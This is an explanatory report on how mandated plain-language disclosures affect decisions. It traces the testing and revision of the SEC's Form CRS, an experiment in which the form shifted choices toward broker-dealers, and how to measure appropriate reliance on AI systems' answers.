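# Mandated plain-language disclosure of AI system limits and its effect on user decisions

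## What disclosure is meant to do and how its success is measured

Mandated disclosure is information that a law or regulator requires a seller or provider to give to the people it serves. Lenders must state their interest rates and fees, doctors must describe the alternatives to an operation, and US financial firms must give new clients a short summary of what they do and what they charge. Lawmakers have begun to apply the same remedy to artificial intelligence, requiring short, plain statements of what a system is, how accurate it is and where it fails. The reader usually has a decision to make, such as which of two kinds of firm to invest $50,000 with, or whether to rely on a chatbot's answer that she can't quickly check. Researchers have several ways to measure whether the statement helped her, and the same statement can appear helpful by one measure and unhelpful by another.

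### The theory of mandated disclosure

Mandated disclosure is meant to help people who know less than the party they are dealing with. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) describe people facing a loan or surgery for the first time, when the lender or surgeon handles such decisions all the time and has interests of their own. Lawmakers respond by requiring the better-informed side to provide a standard set of facts, on the assumption that "more information is better than less". Ben-Shahar and Schneider searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred such mandates, covering businesses such as pawnshops, car-repair shops and dog breeders.

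When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted its investor form, it explained in an economic analysis why sellers might not volunteer the facts (Federal Register, 2019). An investor looking for a financial firm stops searching when the trouble of examining one more outweighs the likely benefit. If she does not know that there are different kinds of firm, she underestimates that benefit and stops too soon. She may then pay more than she expected, or get occasional recommendations when she wanted continuing advice. She may also stay with the firm for years because moving money is costly and she trusts the person she deals with. Firms have little reason to prevent this, since explaining the whole market to a customer costs money and helps competitors, and some firms profit from customers who would be better off elsewhere. A required summary,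 with the same headings in the same order from every firm, should make searching easier and poor matches rarer.

The SEC justified the rule by arguing that it would lead to better matches between investors and firms. Greater understanding is a step toward that goal, so an investor who understands more but picks a worse firm has not received the intended benefit.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think mandated disclosure "chronically fails". A mandate succeeds only if lawmakers pick the right facts, disclosers assemble and present them faithfully, and readers read them, understand them and use them in a decision. They add that the costs generally far exceed the benefits, and that disclosure drives out better regulation. They are criticizing the standard package that a law requires, and do not deny that information can help people decide. *Defending Disclosure*, a review of their later book in The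 Regulatory Review, argues that they overreach and pass over many situations in which mandates do seem to work.

The SEC also rejected the general criticism, though it conceded a good deal in the Federal Register. Readers give too much weight to whatever they see first, and their attention runs out. Disclosing a conflict of interest can also change how the adviser and client behave. An adviser who has admitted to a conflict may feel free to act on it, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. A client who learns that her adviser earns a fee if she signs up may feel some pressure to help him earn it.

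### Broker-dealers, investment advisers and Form CRS

A broker-dealer trades for clients, earns mainly a commission on each transaction and usually leaves the decisions to the client, though it may recommend particular trades. An investment adviser gives continuing advice on a whole portfolio and usually charges a yearly percentage of its value; about 12,700 of the roughly 13,300 advisers registered with the SEC in 2018 charged this way. Advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation of care and loyalty that covers the whole relationship. Courts established this duty, according to InvestmentNews' *Fiduciary advocates raise alarm about SEC limits on term 'fiduciary'*, and the statute that governs advisers does not mention it. Broker-dealers must follow a newer rule, the SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), which requires them to act in the customer's best interest when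 they make a recommendation, without putting their own interest first. They cannot satisfy the rule by disclosure alone.

Whether a broker or an adviser is the better choice depends on the investor. The SEC gives two examples in the Federal Register. An investor who trades often may do better paying an adviser a fixed percentage than paying a broker a commission on every trade. An investor who wants to hold a few index funds for years may do better paying a broker once.

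*Investment Advisers and Broker-Dealers* (Hung, Clancy and colleagues, 2008), a study commissioned by the SEC, surveyed 654 people and held six focus groups. Many participants did not understand how investment advisers and broker-dealers differ in duties, titles, services or fees. They partly blamed the dozens of job titles in use and advertisements that claim "We do it all." Most were nonetheless satisfied with their own financial professional. The confusion persisted after participants received a fact sheet on the two types of firm, an early hint that a short document might not be enough.

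Form CRS, the relationship summary that the SEC adopted in 2019, is such a document. Since mid-2020, broker-dealers and investment advisers have had to give it to retail investors, meaning individuals who invest for personal or household purposes. The SEC's compliance guide, *Form CRS Relationship Summary; Amendments to Form ADV*, lists the requirements. The firm must write the form in plain English, under fixed headings that cover its services, fees, conflicts of interest, standard of conduct and disciplinary history. The limit is two pages, or four if the firm offers both brokerage and advisory services and describes them together. An adviser must deliver the form by the time the client enters a contract, and a broker-dealer by its first recommendation, order or account opening, whichever comes earliest.

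Some tests of Form CRS used the 2018 draft, which was worded differently from the final form. In the draft, advisers told clients that they were under a "fiduciary standard" that "covers our entire investment advisory relationship with you". In the final form, they promise instead to act in the client's "best interest", and SEC staff (2021) had to remind firms of the change because some were still copying from the draft. Readers in those tests therefore saw a contrast between the two types of firm that the final form no longer makes in those words.

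### Four yardsticks

The psychologists Wan and Lighthall (2022), in *Disclosure of Investment Advisor and Broker-Dealer Relationships*, who ran the experiment in which Form CRS moved choices toward broker-dealers, sort the ways of judging a disclosure into three groups: people's impressions of it, their attention and comprehension, and their decisions. The SEC's talk of good and poor matches calls for one more. From the most lenient to the strictest, the yardsticks are:

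1. People say that the disclosure helped them.
2. They answer more factual questions correctly after reading it. The rise in correct answers is the comprehension gain.
3. Their choices change. The choice shift is the change in the share of people who pick each option, whether or not it is good for them.
4. Their choices become more suitable. A suitable choice is the option that serves a given person best by a benchmark stated in advance, such as cost or accuracy.

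People's impressions of a disclosure are the easiest measure of its success to collect and the least informative. People tend to believe that relevant information ought to help, so they report that it did. Wan and Lighthall cite a review of medical disclosures in which patients were highly satisfied with what their doctors had told them but poorly recalled which operation they had undergone, their diagnosis and the risks they had faced.

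Factual questions help identify people who did not read a disclosure, because goodwill alone is less likely to produce correct answers. In one experiment that Wan and Lighthall describe, participants spent about a minute on a privacy document that should have taken thirty minutes to read, and 98 percent agreed to a clause that gave away their first-born child. Correct answers do not show what people do with the knowledge, however. An investor can learn that advisers charge a percentage of assets without working out how much she would pay.

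Wan and Lighthall call changed decisions "arguably the most relevant index", because information campaigns exist to alter behaviour. This measure works when a campaign aims for a particular change. If a notice is meant to keep people out of expensive payday loans, fewer loans count as success. Form CRS has no such aim, because the SEC did not set out to favour either type of firm, so a shift toward one of them could be good or bad. The shift could also be steering, meaning that it results from what the form stresses or omits, regardless of which option suits the reader.

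A disclosure can pass the first three yardsticks and fail the last, as an example from financial advice shows. *Which Financial Professional is Best for You?*, an investor guide by Schock, the SEC's director of investor education, gives typical prices from before June 2020. A broker charged $50 to $100 in commission on a $5,000 purchase, and an adviser charged 1.5 percent of the account a year. Suppose an investor with $50,000 makes two $5,000 trades a month and plans to use an adviser whose fee covers her trades. She reads the form, finds it helpful, and learns that the adviser's fee recurs every year while the broker charges by the trade. She answers the questions about fees correctly, but the yearly fee puts her off, so she switches to the broker. Her 24 trades a year now cost her $1,200 to $2,400, when the adviser would have charged $750.

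Her neighbour has the same sum, reads the same form and makes the same switch, but he buys ten holdings of $5,000 and doesn't trade them. He pays $500 to $1,000 once, whereas the adviser would have charged about $750 every year. A researcher who counted only switches to brokers would record the same result for both.

The example also shows why someone has to set the benchmark, including prices, beforehand. Wan and Lighthall note that commissions have been falling toward zero. At zero commission, the active trader also pays less at the broker, and the remaining question is whether she needs the advice she gave up. Cost is only one possible benchmark, and a person who will never look at her account again may be right to pay more to have someone monitor it.

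Disclosure's effect on outcomes is harder to measure than its effect on choices, because many other things also affect outcomes. A well-known study credited restaurant hygiene grades with a large fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Wan and Lighthall report that the effect disappeared when other researchers reanalysed the data with surrounding counties as a control group.

### Choosing a product and relying on one

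An investor chooses a firm once. Someone who uses an AI system also chooses the system, but she then has to decide whether to accept, check or ignore each answer it gives. A disclosure can improve one kind of decision without improving the other. For example, a figure for average accuracy may help her choose between two chatbots, but it doesn't show which of their answers are wrong.

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting its output when it is right, or declining to use a system that would do better than the user. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, distinguishes both from trust. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it, while reliance is behaviour that they can observe. A person may distrust a system and still have to use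 it, so a survey in which users report less trust after a warning does not establish that they caught more errors.

To observe reliance, experimenters usually have the participant answer a question alone, then show her the AI system's advice, then let her answer again. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed proceed in steps like these. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme that sorts the results by who was right at the start:

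| Participant's first answer | AI advice | What she does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct reliance on AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her answer | Underreliance |

The scheme cannot show whether a participant relied on the system when the two agreed from the start. Its definition of overreliance is therefore narrower than the everyday one, which also covers people who ask the system first and never form a view of their own, as many chatbot users do.

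Evaluations need to count both overreliance and underreliance, because a disclosure can reduce one while increasing the other. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and its users accept every answer, so they overrely 20 times. A warning then makes them reject one answer in five, without knowing which are wrong. They reject 4 wrong answers and 16 right ones. Overreliance has fallen from 20 cases to 16, which looks like success, but underreliance has risen from 0 to 16. If the users get half of the 20 rejected questions right by themselves, they finish with 74 correct answers instead of 80.

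*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that some researchers measure the joint result instead of the two errors, asking whether a person decides more accurately with the system than alone. The warning in the example passes that test. Users who would score 50 alone score 74 with the system, even though they lost six correct answers because of the warning. Judging the disclosure itself requires comparing them with similar users who have the same system but no disclosure. Final accuracy in that comparison is the equivalent, for AI answers, of suitability in the choice of a financial firm.

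An intervention meant to improve users' reliance on AI may not improve it, and may make it worse. Raees and Papangelis coded how interventions such as explanations of the AI system's advice affected appropriate reliance in the studies they reviewed. Seven studies showed a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect.

### Kinds of AI disclosure

Proposals and laws on AI disclosure call for several kinds of notice, which bear on different user decisions. A general warning is a statement that an AI system can be wrong, with no information about how often or on what; a vetoed New York bill would have required one. This kind of warning bears on how far people rely on a single answer. An accuracy label is a figure or badge that shows how often a system is right on some test, and it can affect both which system people pick and how far they follow it. Other notices disclose that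 people are dealing with an AI rather than a human, or that the service earns money from what it recommends. Like the conflicts section of Form CRS, these notices concern the source of the advice and leave the reader to work out how much to discount it.

Model documentation has a different audience. Its best-known form is the model card, a structured document in which a developer states a model's intended uses, test results and limits. The most likely reader is a deployer, an organisation such as a hospital or bank that uses an AI system it did not build. The deployer's choice affects patients or customers, so testing whether those people understand the document would not show how it influenced that choice.

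## What investors understood when Form CRS was tested

The SEC published a draft of Form CRS in April 2018 and adopted a revised version in June 2019. In between, two research teams had ordinary investors read the draft. Angela Hung, who had also led the 2008 study of investor confusion, led the RAND Corporation's research for the SEC. Kleimann Communication Group, which designs and tests consumer documents, did the other study for consumer and financial planning groups. Both used the SEC's four-page mock-up for a dual registrant, a firm that offers both brokerage and advisory accounts. Most of the mock-up was in two columns, with brokerage on the left and advice on the right, and it ended with ten questions for the reader to ask the firm.

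### RAND's survey

RAND showed the mock-up to members of its American Life Panel, a standing group chosen to represent the US population. RAND sampled 1,816 panel members, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Releases Investor Testing Report on Form CRS* (2018), and 1,460 people completed the survey, according to the IAA, the investment advisers' trade association.

The SEC reported in the Federal Register that nearly 90 percent of respondents said Form CRS would help them make more informed decisions about accounts and services, and more than 80 percent said it would help them compare accounts at different firms. About three in four said it helped them understand key terms and conflicts of interest, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC tests show investors don't understand disclosure form for brokers, advisers*.

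Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, said in *Investor Testing of the Proposed Relationship Summary for Investment Advisers and Broker-Dealers* (2018), a press release, that RAND's results "support our efforts" to give investors a clear and concise summary. The advocacy groups' *Sign On Letter re RAND Investor Testing of Form CRS* (2018) called the same report "compelling evidence" that the form failed to support an informed choice. The survey could not settle this disagreement, because RAND asked people how easy they found each section and did not check whether they had understood it.

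Respondents also rated individual sections less favourably than the form overall. More than a third found the section on fees difficult or very difficult. The Consumer Federation of America (2018), an association of consumer groups, counted 77.8 percent of respondents as rating the services section favourably, but most of them had picked the middle answer, "just right", and only 32.3 percent of respondents called the section easy or very easy. While 57 percent thought the form was too long, the most common answer when RAND asked about each section separately was to keep its length the same.

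### RAND's interviews

RAND also arranged in-person interviews with 31 people in Denver and Pittsburgh, whom it chose for variety in education, age, ethnicity and experience with financial professionals. The interviewers asked some comprehension questions, but RAND cautioned that these did not fully test comprehension. The table shows the survey ratings alongside the difficulties that came up in the interviews.

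| Section of the draft | Survey respondents who found it difficult or very difficult | What some interviewees could not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships and services | 22.3% | How the two kinds of account differ |
| Obligations to the client | 22.9% | The word "fiduciary", and whether the two duties differ |
| Conflicts of interest | 33.5% | How a firm can owe them its loyalty and still have conflicts |
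| Fees and costs | 35.5% | Terms such as "load", "markdown" and "wrap fee" |

The gap between how easy people found the form and how well they understood it was widest in the section on legal obligations. About 77 percent of survey respondents rated that section very easy, easy or just right, but in the interviews, many people did not know what "fiduciary" meant, and some thought both columns said the same thing. The Consumer Federation of America argued that investors who wrongly believe they understand may be at greater risk than those who know they don't. RAND surveyed and interviewed different people, however, so the comparison does not show how many of the 77 percent misunderstood the section.

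Some interviewees misunderstood the difference between brokerage and advisory accounts from the start. Others understood each section as they read it but could not combine the sections afterwards. One seemed to understand the fees section, where the broker says it has an incentive to encourage trading because it charges for each trade. But when the interviewer asked at the end which type of professional has an incentive to encourage frequent buying and selling, the participant answered that there was "probably more incentive on the advisory account".

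The material on conflicts of interest confused many people because it seemed to contradict the promises a page earlier. One participant liked the advisory column, thinking it meant that the adviser would eliminate conflicts, but the draft also allowed advisers to disclose a conflict instead. Other participants were reassured by the admission of conflicts, which they took as a sign that the firm was "transparent or honest". A conflict disclosure that increases trust in this way may leave the client less guarded than before.

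RAND nevertheless concluded that participants had learned something new from the form, and the SEC would later rely on that finding.

### The Kleimann interviews

Kleimann Communication Group's *Final Report on Testing of Proposed Customer Relationship Summary Disclosures* (2018) covers fewer people in more detail. In July 2018 its researchers interviewed 16 people for 90 minutes each, in Philadelphia, a small affluent suburb of Los Angeles and a middle-income suburb of St. Louis. Participants imagined that they had at least $10,000 to invest and no existing account, and that a firm had sent them the form with a letter asking them to choose brokerage or advice. They first read the form, saying aloud whatever came to mind, so that the interviewer's questions would not shape their reactions. They then answered questions on each section with the form in front of them. Some questions only required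 finding a fact, while others required combining facts into a judgment.

Nearly all the investors identified how fees were charged as the main difference between the accounts. Some also noticed that a brokerage client makes the final decision on each trade. Very few could combine the other details into a full understanding of how the services differed.

For example, under the draft, an adviser had to monitor the client's account continuously, but a broker did not unless it agreed to. Some participants understood this. Others assumed that both would monitor the account, including one who said of brokers, "Of course, they would have to."

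The SEC meant readers to compare the broker's duty to act in the client's "best interest" with the adviser's "fiduciary standard". Most participants instead matched "fiduciary standard" with "a number of specific obligations", a phrase from later in the broker's column, because both sounded like regulations. They took "best interest" to mean that their own account would grow or their own goals would be met. Most also expected brokers and advisers to be under the same law because both work in the same industry, so participants dismissed any difference in the text as a matter of phrasing.

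A few participants thought this section presented the brokerage account more favourably. One said it made brokers seem "more for you". At most four people expressed this view in the quotations Kleimann published, but it is an early hint of the shift toward broker-dealers that Wan and Lighthall later found.

Participants became less certain about fees as they read. They had learned early on that brokers charge for transactions, but then they found transaction fees in the adviser's column too, because some advisory accounts charge for trades on top of the yearly percentage. Some participants no longer knew which account would be cheaper for them. A participant in St. Louis, looking at the list of charges, said, "Can I tell you the difference between them? Not really."

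Most participants understood that firms could earn money from other companies by recommending their investments. Few could explain how that might hurt a client, and some expected to benefit through a discount. Nearly all accepted such payments as normal business practice, provided their own interests came first. Many also misread a narrow rule requiring advisers to get a client's approval before trading with the client from the firm's own holdings. They thought the rule covered every investment in which the adviser had a financial interest, and some concluded that a broker could buy such investments without asking them.

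Kleimann attributed part of the confusion to the layout. Participants tried to match each bullet point on the left with the one beside it on the right, but after the opening section the bullets no longer lined up. The draft introduced conflicts of interest under legal obligations and returned to them only after a long section on fees. Most participants said they would skip the section on where to look up a firm's disciplinary record, because they expected the website it named to offer general investment tips. They valued the list of questions at the end, though most thought the form should have answered them.

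### Objections to the studies

Interviews with 16 or 31 people can show that a misunderstanding exists, but not how common it is. Kleimann defended the small sample by citing research in which five participants found 80 percent of a product's usability problems and ten found 90 percent. That research supports using few people to find flaws in a document, but it doesn't justify the Consumer Federation of America's conclusion from the two sets of interviews that "many, if not most, investors" miss key information. Then again, Kleimann's participants were probably better placed than the average reader to understand the form. All 16 had an investment or retirement account, ten had finished college, and they probably read the form more closely than they would have at home.

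Kleimann's sponsors had a stake in the result. They were AARP, which represents older Americans, the Consumer Federation of America and the Financial Planning Coalition, and all three had already filed comments on the SEC's proposal. The federation had long wanted the SEC to put brokers under a strict fiduciary duty, and a form that failed to explain the difference between brokers and advisers strengthened its case. The best reason to trust the result anyway is that RAND, working for the SEC, heard much the same confusion.

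Financial firms also submitted research. In an online survey of 800 adults submitted by Cetera, a financial services group, 61 percent said the draft gave them what they needed to decide between brokerage and advice. That figure, like the results of RAND's survey, reflects opinion.

Both RAND and Kleimann tested only the dual-registrant version. The Consumer Federation of America criticized the RAND study for this and acknowledged that its own study had the same limit. A client of a firm that offers only one service would see a form with no second column, which might be easier to read but harder to use for a comparison. Betterment, an online investment adviser, provided some evidence on the single-service version by commissioning a survey that compared the SEC's draft for advisers with Betterment's own redesign. Of the 154 people who saw the SEC's version, only 22 percent said the information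 was easy to understand, but 83 percent correctly marked as true a statement that some firms benefit financially from recommending certain investments.

That 83 percent is hard to interpret because a person who guesses will get a true-or-false question right half the time, and many investors may have known the answer already. Measuring a gain in comprehension requires comparing people who read the form with people who did not, or testing the same people before and after they read it. RAND and Kleimann did neither, so their interviews are weak evidence of how much the form taught readers, though they are good evidence of what readers still misunderstood afterward.

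The SEC replied that it did not regard any single study as decisive. It considered the studies together with more than 90 feedback forms from individual investors and what it heard from almost 200 people at seven public meetings.

### What the SEC changed

The SEC adopted the final rule on June 5, 2019, by three votes to one, as Forbes, Song and Rosenberg (2019), in *SEC Rules and Guidance for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers*, report. The main changes, with the reasons the SEC gave in the Federal Register, were these:

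| Feature | 2018 draft | 2019 final form | SEC's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to four pages for any firm | Two pages, or four for brokerage and advice combined | Many commenters wanted a shorter form with links to detail |
| Headings | Statements | Questions in a fixed order | Readers look for answers to their own questions; about 60% of RAND's respondents preferred this format |
| Body text | Many sentences supplied by the SEC | Mostly the firm's own words | The standard sentences confused readers and did not fit every firm |
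| Legal duty | "Fiduciary standard" for advisers, "best interest" for brokers | "Best interest" for both | Clearer and more consistent for investors |
| Fees, conflicts and duty | Separate sections | One section | Readers had trouble connecting them |
| Questions to ask | Ten, listed at the end | "Conversation starters" placed in the relevant sections | Investors liked the questions, and the context makes them clearer |
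| Comparison with the other type of firm | Required if a firm offered one service | Removed, with a link to an SEC education page | Some commenters saw it as general education, or as inaccurate for their business |

The SEC also tightened the rule on jargon. The draft allowed a firm to use a technical term without explanation if the firm believed reasonable investors would understand it. The final rule requires a plain-English explanation in every case.

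Several of these changes respond to the interviews. Putting fees beside conflicts should help a reader like the one who forgot which firm profits from frequent trading. The new wording on legal duties removes a word that many readers did not know. But Kleimann's participants had also assumed that brokers and advisers have the same duty, and using identical wording for both gives them no reason to think otherwise. Labour and consumer groups had told the SEC that if it kept two different standards, it would have to spell out the difference.

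The same groups also warned that letting firms write their own text would make the forms harder to compare. The SEC expected the fixed headings to be enough for comparison, and thought that descriptions specific to each firm would make it more meaningful. Firms and trade groups had complained that the standard sentences misdescribed their business. The Consumer Federation of America had objected to making firms compare themselves unfavourably with competitors, citing the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. The SEC kept compulsory wording for a few items, including the legal duty, because it considered such statements purely factual.

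Investors may also have lost some help with choosing an account. The mock-up had advised readers that they might prefer to pay per transaction if they traded rarely, or a yearly percentage if they wanted continuing advice. Once firms wrote most of the text themselves, the SEC could no longer count on every reader seeing that advice.

### The decision not to test again

Consumer groups asked the SEC to test the revised form before adopting it, arguing that the agency could not otherwise know whether the revisions had worked. The SEC refused, saying that it already had extensive evidence and that delay would deprive investors of the form's protection. It added that there was no single version to test, since each firm would now write its own text.

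The SEC mostly cited evidence of people's opinions of the form. It argued that the form's "perceived usefulness" in the surveys and public meetings showed that even the draft would help investors make more informed choices. RAND's own interviews are the best reason to doubt this, because interviewees misunderstood a form that survey respondents had rated highly. The SEC acknowledged "some gaps in understanding" but stressed that participants had still learned important facts.

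The argument about variety is stronger, though it doesn't rule out testing. Researchers could have written several realistic forms under the new instructions and checked whether readers understood the duties, fees and conflicts in each. The SEC answered that no set of samples could represent firms with such different services. Instead it ordered its staff to review a sample of the real forms once firms had filed them, starting in mid-2020. Staff can tell from such a review whether firms followed the instructions, but not whether investors understand the forms.

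### What firms wrote

SEC staff published their findings in December 2021, in the SEC's *Staff Statement Regarding Form CRS Disclosures* (2021). They had reviewed forms from a varied cross-section of firms and found some good ones, with direct explanations of fees and concrete examples of conflicts. They also found many kinds of failure:

- **Jargon and disclaimers.** Some firms used terms such as "riskless principal" and "in arrears" without explaining them. Some added footnotes in small print to deny that the form created any obligation.
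- **Vague fees.** Some firms disclosed an "advisory fee" without explaining whether it depended on the client's assets or how often the client would pay it.
- **Softened conflicts.** Firms wrote that they "may" have a conflict without explaining when. Others described how their code of ethics reduced the conflict, which the rules forbid because it distracts from the conflict itself.
- **Missing or altered items.** Some left out required headings or conversation starters. Others added explanations to the question about disciplinary history, where the rules allow only a yes or no.
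- **Marketing.** Some firms claimed to meet the "highest possible legal standard".
- **Poor access.** Some put the form several clicks away from their home page, or behind a link with a label such as "regulatory disclosures". In some cases staff could not find it at all.

The staff referred to "some" and "many" firms without giving counts, so their statement does not show how common each failure was. Several of the failures affect topics that had confused readers in 2018. An investor cannot work out her yearly cost from even a plainly written form if it omits how the firm calculates its fee. Much of the boilerplate appeared to come from templates that firms had shared without adapting them, although the SEC had dropped standard sentences to get descriptions that fitted each firm.

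In July 2021 the SEC also announced settlements penalising 21 investment advisers and six broker-dealers that had failed to file and deliver their forms on time. In November 2025 the SEC staff's *Frequently Asked Questions on Form CRS* still directed firms to the 2019 text of the form as the current version.

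## The experiment in which Form CRS moved choices toward broker-dealers

Unlike RAND and Kleimann, Wan and Lighthall questioned each participant before and after reading Form CRS, so they could measure what people learned and whether they changed their choice of account. They found that people understood more after reading the form and that their choices moved substantially toward broker-dealers, but the move depended heavily on which version they read.

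### Design and scoring

Wan and Lighthall recruited 696 adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $5 each. They excluded people who failed attention checks, typed nonsense or took an extreme amount of time, leaving 618. Just over half of these counted as experienced investors because they answered yes to at least three of six questions, such as whether they had ever held stocks or mutual funds.

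Each participant read one of two randomly assigned documents. One was the SEC's 2018 mock-up, which RAND and Kleimann had also tested. The other was a redesign by Kleimann, supported by AARP, with about 45 percent fewer words. Participants spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the mock-up and 4.2 minutes on the redesign.

Before and after reading, participants imagined that they had money to invest but no existing account, and that they had contacted a firm offering both brokerage and advice. They had to choose one of the two services. The scenario did not mention a sum, a goal or a price. Participants also rated the strength of their preference from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the choice and the rating into a scale from -100 (certain of the broker) to 100 (certain of the adviser).

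The comprehension test asked which type of professional fitted a description. Participants answered with a slider that had broker-dealers at one end, investment advisers at the other and "both" in the middle. If the right answer was one type, the correct end scored 100, the middle 50 and the wrong end 0. If the right answer was "both", the middle scored 100 and either end 50, because naming one type was half right. The researchers averaged the scores on seven questions. They analysed an eighth question, on who monitors the account, separately because they read the two documents as giving different answers to it.

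The lowest possible score under this system is 50 on questions whose answer is "both", and if points fall evenly from the middle of the slider to the ends, random answers will average 75. Wan and Lighthall nevertheless used 50 as the chance score for every question, and concluded that participants began with better-than-chance knowledge on all of them. On the three "both" questions, participants initially scored 73 to 77, about what random answers would produce.

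### What participants learned

Participants rated the form about 81 out of 100 for helpfulness, whichever version they had read. Their average comprehension score rose from about 67 to 77, and three in four people improved. The gains varied by question:

| Which professionals... | Right answer | Average score before | Change after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| owe clients a fiduciary standard | Adviser | 55.6 | +17.3 |
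| charge mainly by the amount of the client's assets | Adviser | 62.2 | +17.0 |
| have a transaction-based relationship with the client | Broker | 63.0 | +13.4 |
| earn mainly commissions | Broker | 63.1 | +10.1 |
| have an incentive to sell products of companies they have ties to | Both | 76.8 | +8.6 |
| have an incentive to sell products that earn them more | Both | 76.2 | +6.2 |
| recommend trades but leave the final decision to the client | Both | 73.2 | -2.1 |

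The largest gain was on the fiduciary standard, a term many of RAND's interviewees had not understood. But the question used the form's own word, so participants could answer correctly by remembering which column the word appeared in, without knowing what a fiduciary must do.

The small decline on the last question may be due to a flaw in the question. Some advisory clients approve each trade and others let the adviser trade without asking, so "both" is right only for some accounts.

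### How choices changed

Before reading Form CRS, 480 of the 618 participants (77.7 percent) chose the adviser. Afterwards, 380 did (61.5 percent). Of the participants, 133 switched from the adviser to the broker, 33 switched the other way, and 452 kept their original choice.

Some of this shift toward brokers might have happened without any form. Every participant read one of the two documents, so there was no group that answered the question twice without reading anything in between. Some people may take being asked again as a hint to reconsider, and others may not have cared much the first time. Since more than three-quarters first chose the adviser, most people who switched for these reasons would end up with the broker.

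This could matter a good deal, because people switched at similar rates from both starting choices, about 28 percent of those who first chose an adviser and 24 percent of those who first chose a broker. If everyone had switched at the overall rate of 27 percent, adviser choices would have fallen by 15 points, nearly all of the observed change. Wan and Lighthall also found that people with the strongest initial preference for advisers moved furthest toward brokers. The same problem affects this finding, since someone who starts at one end of a scale can only move in one direction.

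Comparing the two documents avoids the problem, because both groups answered twice and chance decided who read what.

### The result by version

The paper includes a table of switchers by version, from which the net movement can be worked out:

| | SEC's longer form | Shorter form |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 308 | 310 |
| Switched from adviser to broker | 100 | 33 |
| Switched from broker to adviser | 11 | 22 |
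| Kept their choice | 197 | 255 |
| Net movement toward brokers | 89 people (28.9 points) | 11 people (3.5 points) |

Nearly all the net movement came from the longer form. Among the shorter form's readers, 55 people switched, 33 in one direction and 22 in the other, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. If the two groups started out alike, as random assignment makes likely, about 49 percent of the longer form's readers ended up choosing the adviser, compared with 74 percent of the shorter form's. The overall fall of 16 points averages these two very different results, so it doesn't describe the effect of either form well.

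The two versions did not differ detectably in comprehension gains or ratings of helpfulness. A regulator who had tested them with an opinion survey and a quiz would have found no reason to prefer either, even though the share of readers choosing advisers was 25 percentage points lower with one version than with the other. This difference in choices looks like steering, since there was no measured difference in how much people learned.

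Wan and Lighthall describe the difference between the versions mainly as one of length, and suggest that experienced investors got more out of the longer document. But the two documents also differed in content, and several of those differences could have moved choices:

- **Cost.** In the longer form, people read that they may prefer to pay by the transaction if they trade rarely, that an asset-based fee may cost more, and that they owe it every quarter "even if you do not buy or sell". The shorter form had no such comparison.
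- **Labels.** The shorter form called brokerage a "sales relationship" and advice a relationship of "trust and confidence". The longer form used neither phrase.
- **Duties.** The shorter form described the adviser's duty as the highest legal standard, and stressed in capitals that the broker does not monitor the account. The longer form put both points more mildly.
- **Order.** Brokers came first in the longer form and advisers came first in the shorter one. The SEC itself had acknowledged that readers give extra weight to what they see first.

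Some direct evidence about the labels comes from Kleimann's finding, quoted by the Institute for the Fiduciary Standard (2021), that many participants were "less comfortable" with the sales wording and had "somewhat negative attitudes" toward brokerage accounts. The Institute argues for plainer disclosure of the difference between brokers and advisers, and the redesign's sponsors included groups that wanted brokers under a stricter duty. The shorter form is therefore not a neutral baseline. The longer form may have pushed readers toward brokers, the shorter one may have pushed them away, or both.

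The experiment varied length and wording together, so it can't separate their effects. Testing them separately would take at least two more documents, a long one with the "sales" language and a short one with the cost comparison, and ideally a version of each with the columns reversed.

Readers of the longer form were the ones who turned away from advisers, but it seems unlikely that they did so because they overlooked the advisers' continuing service. On a separate question about who monitors the account, 0 meant only brokers and 100 meant only advisers. The average answer rose from 66 to 85 among readers of the longer form and from 65 to 77 among readers of the shorter one.

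### Which facts went with the shift

Wan and Lighthall then examined whether people who learned a particular fact also moved further on the preference scale. They used a regression, a statistical model that estimated each fact's link to the movement while holding the other facts fixed. Four of the seven facts had a clear link. Each extra point gained on the question about asset-based fees was associated with a move of 0.26 points toward brokers. The corresponding moves were 0.53 and 0.37 points toward brokers for the two questions about conflicts, and 0.19 points toward advisers for the fiduciary question.

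Multiplying these figures by the average gains gives a rough estimate of each fact's contribution. Learning about asset-based fees accounts for 4.4 points of movement toward brokers, and learning about the two shared conflicts accounts for 6.9. Learning about the fiduciary standard accounts for 3.3 points back toward advisers. In the model, the average participant moved about 14 points toward brokers overall.

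The obvious explanation for the fee result is that an investor who learns the adviser takes a percentage of her whole account every year may expect to pay more than she would in commissions. Wan and Lighthall also suggest this, for investors who do not trade often.

The result for conflicts is odder, since both of those questions were about something brokers and advisers have in common. Learning about a shared conflict can still favour brokers if readers had expected it only of them. Suppose a reader trusts advisers 8 out of 10 and brokers 5 out of 10, because she assumes that only brokers earn more by selling certain products, and she is willing to pay extra for the more trustworthy option. She then reads that advisers can have the same incentive and lowers her trust in them to 6. Her trust in brokers stays at 5 because she already suspected them. Advisers now lead by one point instead of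 three, so she has less reason to pay extra for an adviser. Wan and Lighthall offer a similar account, in which readers realise that the highest standard of conduct does not free advisers from conflicts.

A reader who says that both brokers and advisers have conflicts of interest is right, but it is less clear whether the form improved her understanding. The test did not ask how serious the conflicts are or how they differ. A broker earns more when the client trades, and an adviser earns more when the client adds money to the account. The longer form also described payments from fund companies in almost the same words in both columns, which may have encouraged readers to treat the conflicts as equal. When the correct answer was "both", people gained points by moving the slider toward the middle, so some may have scored higher only because they had become less sure.

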